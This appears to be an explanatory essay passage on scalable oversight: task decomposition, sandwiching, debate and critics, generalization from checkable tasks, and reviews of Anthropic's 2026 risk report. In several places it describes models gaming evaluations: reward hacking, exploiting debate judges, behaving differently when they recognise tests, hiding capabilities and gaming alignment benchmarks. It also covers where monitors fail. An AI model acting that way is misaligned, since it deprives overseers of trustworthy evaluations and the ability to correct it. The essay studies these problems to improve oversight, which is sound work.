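All these methods depend on someone knowing the right answers to some cases. In social work, criminal justice and much of healthcare, there may be no single right answer. Suppose a tool predicts whether a child will be in care within two years, but a social worker who receives a report about that child has to decide whether the family needs a visit now. Even a perfect record of which children later went into care would not show which visits were worthwhile.

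*Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) proposes a different goal for such settings, "critical use", which means weighing an AI's prediction against things the person knows and the AI does not. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's help, working through cases faster than they could on the job and without consequences for any family. Their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. They drew on the written accounts of each case, which the AI did not have, to explain their decisions.

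This is a reasonable goal, because some errors occur when the system lacks information, and a person can notice what is missing without knowing the outcome. A lawyer who remembers a client mentioning an amendment can distrust an answer based on a file that does not include it. But agreeing with experienced workers does not guarantee accuracy. Experienced screeners seldom learn what happened to the families they decided not to visit, so novices who learn to imitate them may pick up their mistakes as well.

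## Overseeing systems whose answers people cannot check

Until now, someone could usually supply the right answer about a contract, even if it took outside counsel an hour. Suppose the system is then used for a company takeover. It reads 40,000 documents and reports that no supplier could cancel its contract because of the sale. At 15 minutes a document, one lawyer would need about five years to check this, and would probably make more mistakes than the system. A lawyer who disagreed with the report would therefore usually be wrong, and someone reading the report might see no sign of an error in it.

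*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. People need special methods for this because they cannot judge the results themselves, and for the same reason they cannot easily tell whether a method works. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the practical question of what an overseer should do when a system trained with such a method appears to misbehave. The overseer may have caught an error or misunderstood a good answer.

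### Splitting a task into parts

One approach is to divide a question until a person can check each part:

1. A person or a model lists smaller questions whose answers would settle the original one.
2. They split any that are still too hard to check.
3. The model answers the smallest questions, and people check its answers.
4. The model combines the checked answers, level by level, into an answer to the original question.

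In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits a question into parts, the model answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model on the combined answers so that it can answer larger parts directly, and they repeat the process with harder questions.

If an answer depends on 100 parts, and each is right 99% of the time independently of the others, all 100 will be right only 37% of the time. To raise that to 99%, each part would have to be right 99.99% of the time.

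The split can also leave out a question. Suppose each part of the takeover review concerns a single document. The system might read both the original contract and the amendment correctly but never consider which prevails. Every part would pass its check, and the report would still be wrong. The people checking would learn which documents the system tends to misread, but nothing about errors that involve two documents.

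When a task is split up to make it easier to check, some parts may be nearly as hard to judge as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety research, which is judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a later model is secretly scheming. Experts may disagree, and a wrong judgment could undermine every conclusion that rests on the experiment. According to the paper, current methods rely on the assumption that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

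*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees for a person who checks one model's claims over several rounds. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates are needed for each application, and in practice somebody would have to measure them on claims already known to be true or false. An average rate could also hide a failure region, since a check that passes 1% of false claims overall might pass half of the false claims about amendments.

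### Non-experts with a model and experts with the answers

Researchers can test whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do by choosing a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help. Once they think they have succeeded, experts grade the result. Researchers then improve the method and try again, to find one that works the first time, before any expert has looked at the answers.

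Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts and people could use the model only by chatting with it. One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. The other answered 100 questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which was not enough time to read the story. Each group then answered 100 other questions without the model.

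| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The people got better on average, and those answering exam questions also wrote that they had come to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. This local distrust led to useful tactics. Some people asked about each answer option in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. With the stories, people asked for a quotation and then looked it up.

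However, the participants learned this while being shown the correct answer after every question. The researchers acknowledge that this removed one of the main difficulties of real oversight, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. They also did not test whether people could predict the model's errors. Accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the questions, so any later learning had little effect on results.

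People also became too confident. On the exam questions, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. The group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 of these questions, but the group was right on only 81% of them. These numbers are rough because each group had only four people. The researchers had excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model.

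The model dates from 2022, and leading models now do better on such exams alone than these people did with help. Researchers can move to harder tasks, but only while experts still outperform the model, because nobody can grade the overseers once a system is better than every expert.

### Critics and debates

A second model, called a critic, can help by looking for mistakes. Suppose the takeover report is wrong because of an amendment on page 312 of one file. A lawyer would be unlikely to find that page without help, but could read it in a few minutes if the critic pointed it out.

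The full debate method, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, has two equally capable models defend opposite answers. They take turns arguing and attacking each other's arguments, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that honesty will be the best way to win for models trained to do so, because refuting a lie should be easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer.

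*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate beat consultancy in early experiments where the models could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. The advantage shrank when the judge could read everything. Written critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The score averaged the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of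 models and made no significant difference for the other two.

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique changed almost nothing. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. With only five pairs, it is still a hypothesis that these two conditions explain when debate helps.

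In the successful pairs, the judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's. In effect, the judges adopted the critic's judgment, including its weaknesses. The critic's most common mistake was to endorse a wrong solution. Since leading models share many errors, this could leave most errors in a failure region uncorrected. Suppose a critic exposes 90% of the contract system's errors on ordinary contracts but only 10% of those on amended ones, because it also tends to answer from the original clause. If the judge corrects every error the critic exposes, the number of errors in 10,000 contracts falls from 80 to 56, but 54 of the remaining errors are on amended contracts.

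*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence about human judges. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. One was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two claims, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

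| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |

All three improvements with debate were statistically significant, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and a group of that size would do at least as well by guessing about 9% of the time. The comparison also favors debate somewhat, because the researchers told the consultant which claim to defend, whether or not it was true. A model that chose its own answer would probably have argued for the truth more often.

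The most confident judges were right more often. Of all the judges who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. However, this confident group made up only 28% of the total. An overseer could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts need a second opinion, though one in four of the most confident verdicts would still be wrong.

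These judges each read only one debate, so they had no opportunity to learn where the models tended to mislead them. Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over to a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The second figure was not significantly better than chance, so the evidence is too weak to support their suggestion that the benefit transfers. Even a clear result would have shown that people had learned about aircraft, rather than about the models' weaknesses.

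AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that change could be due to chance, and a small open model's fell from 72% to 48%. These results may differ from Elasky and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A judge can work through a program to see whether an objection is correct, but can do little to check a claim about aviation policy beyond comparing it with what it already knows.

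Debate may also help less as the gap between system and overseer grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and others found that debate held up best among several kinds of oversight, but that every kind succeeded less often against stronger systems. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. In another study that year, training with debate improved models' mathematical reasoning, but they also learned to exploit the judge.

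### Training on tasks with known answers

Developers can also train a model on tasks that people or programs can check and hope that it behaves as well on the rest. They reward it for correct answers, then test it on harder tasks whose answers they kept out of training. If it passes, they use it on tasks that nobody can check. This could work if the model already has the necessary ability and only needs to learn to use it. In a related design called weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the imperfect answers of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor.

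Two studies in 2024 reported that training on easy problems alone could bring a model close to its best performance on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found instead that the benefit was limited and weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. Training on hard problems did not reliably help with easy ones either, so a model that passes a difficult test may still fail on easier questions that nobody thought worth checking.

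*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on generalizing from easy problems to harder ones. Most training methods that used only easy problems also improved results on harder ones, for example when models trained on three-step plans had to make five-step plans. The two findings may be compatible because two extra steps is a small increase in difficulty. But when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative. For the contract system, this suggests that training on amendments written as formal deeds might do little to improve how it handles amendments made in an exchange of letters.

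Most of this work measures average accuracy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) comes closer to locating failures, because it trains a classifier to predict which questions a strong model can answer. The paper reports "a degree of generalization" to reading comprehension, common sense and school mathematics after training the classifier only on science exam questions. The classifier still had to learn from questions with known answers.

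According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Whether unchecked cases resemble checked ones

All these methods rely on the same inference from two premises. The first premise is that the method works on cases where somebody knows the answers. The second is that the other cases resemble those in every way that affects whether the method works. The conclusion is that it works on the other cases too. Experiments can establish the first premise, but the second needs a separate argument.

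That argument is easy to make when chance decides which cases people check. If a computer picks 300 contracts at random for counsel to check, the contracts it leaves out should be like the ones it picked. The argument is harder to make when something about a case makes it impossible to check. Counsel can readily check contracts with complete files and clear wording. Contracts that nobody can check are more likely to have missing pages or conflicting documents, and a system that mishandles amendments is likely to do badly on those.

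Checking more of the contracts that people can settle does not show how often the system errs on the rest. Suppose counsel can settle 90% of contracts and nobody can settle the other 10%. If the system has an error rate of 0.8% on the first group, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.72% (no errors in the second group) to 10.72% (all errors). Even if the system made no errors on the first group, the range would be just as wide, from 0% to 10%.

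Training is another reason to expect models to perform differently on tasks whose answers cannot be checked. When a program can check answers, developers can reward a model for correct ones. Otherwise they often have to rely on ratings from people or other models, which reward answers that look correct. Elasky and colleagues note that progress has been slower in areas such as creative writing and the design of experiments, where programs cannot easily check the results. Tasks whose answers cannot be checked could therefore form a failure region in which the errors are unusually convincing.

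Overseers do not always need the second premise. If a critic points to the amendment on page 312, the lawyer can read the page and reject the report, whatever the critic's record on other files. The lawyer needs that record only when the critic finds nothing, because that result is reassuring only if the critic usually notices such errors. People can also accept a valid formal proof without relying on a track record, provided that the coded statement means what its author intended. The premise matters most when people accept an answer because a method that usually works has found nothing wrong with it.

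Researchers could also test the premise by sorting cases according to how long an expert needs to check them, then seeing whether a method does worse on the ten-day cases than on the ten-minute ones. A method that did equally well on all of them would deserve more trust on cases that no expert could finish checking. The results on training and debate give little reason to expect such consistent performance, since both tended to help less as the gap grew.

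### Questions that become checkable later

A better test would use questions that nobody can answer yet but whose answers will become known, such as whether an experiment will replicate or how a court will interpret a disputed clause. Researchers would first record the system's answers and the overseers' judgments of them. Once the correct answers were known, they would compare the overseers' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on similar questions that experts could already answer when the test began.

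This is the best reply to the doubt about the second premise, because nobody can check the answers when the overseers judge them. No answer key could have been in the training data, and no developer could have rewarded the model for getting these questions right. If overseers did as well on them as on the checkable ones, it would be hard to argue that checkability itself makes the difference. With about 200 questions of each kind, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

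The test would still provide little information about narrow failure regions, because a region covering 2% of questions would contribute only about four of the 200. The vendor may also have replaced the system by the time the answers are known. Researchers could save time by using a model whose training data ends before the answers became public, but whoever wrote the questions would know the outcomes and might choose questions that seem fair only in hindsight.

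Questions that are eventually settled may also differ from those that never are. A court is more likely to rule on a clause when a lot of money depends on it, and many questions about the takeover will never reach a court. Success on the settled questions would provide evidence about some answers that people cannot check today, but applying that evidence to the remaining questions would still depend on how closely they resemble the settled ones.

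### Anthropic's risk report

AI companies already have to make this kind of inference about their own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. A misaligned model tends to act against its developers' intentions. The rating was "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

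Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations and is therefore a kind of failure region. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues instead that the expected harm is low.

One argument against pervasive misalignment in current Anthropic models is that experience with earlier models suggests it is unlikely. The earlier models are the checked cases, and the inference works only if the new models resemble them. Anthropic's list of limitations includes several reasons they might not. For example, capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tested cases do not represent the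 untested ones.

In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

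The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks before publication.

If a method often misses a problem, a clean result should only slightly lower an evaluator's estimate that the problem exists. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and the tests raise an alarm for 40% of misaligned models and 5% of others. After a clean result, the chance is still 6.6%. If the tests instead caught 95% of misaligned models, it would fall to 0.6%. The evaluator cannot easily find out which detection rate is closer to the truth, because nobody has a collection of advanced models already known to be misaligned in the ways that matter. Researchers can test the method on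 models they have deliberately made misaligned, but this again assumes that those models resemble the ones the evaluator is worried about.

A test can also become less informative once developers train models to do well on it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

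An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is easier to check than one about its intentions, since testers can set tasks and see whether the model succeeds. However, a model might hide what it can do, and the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more non-public information to assess the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
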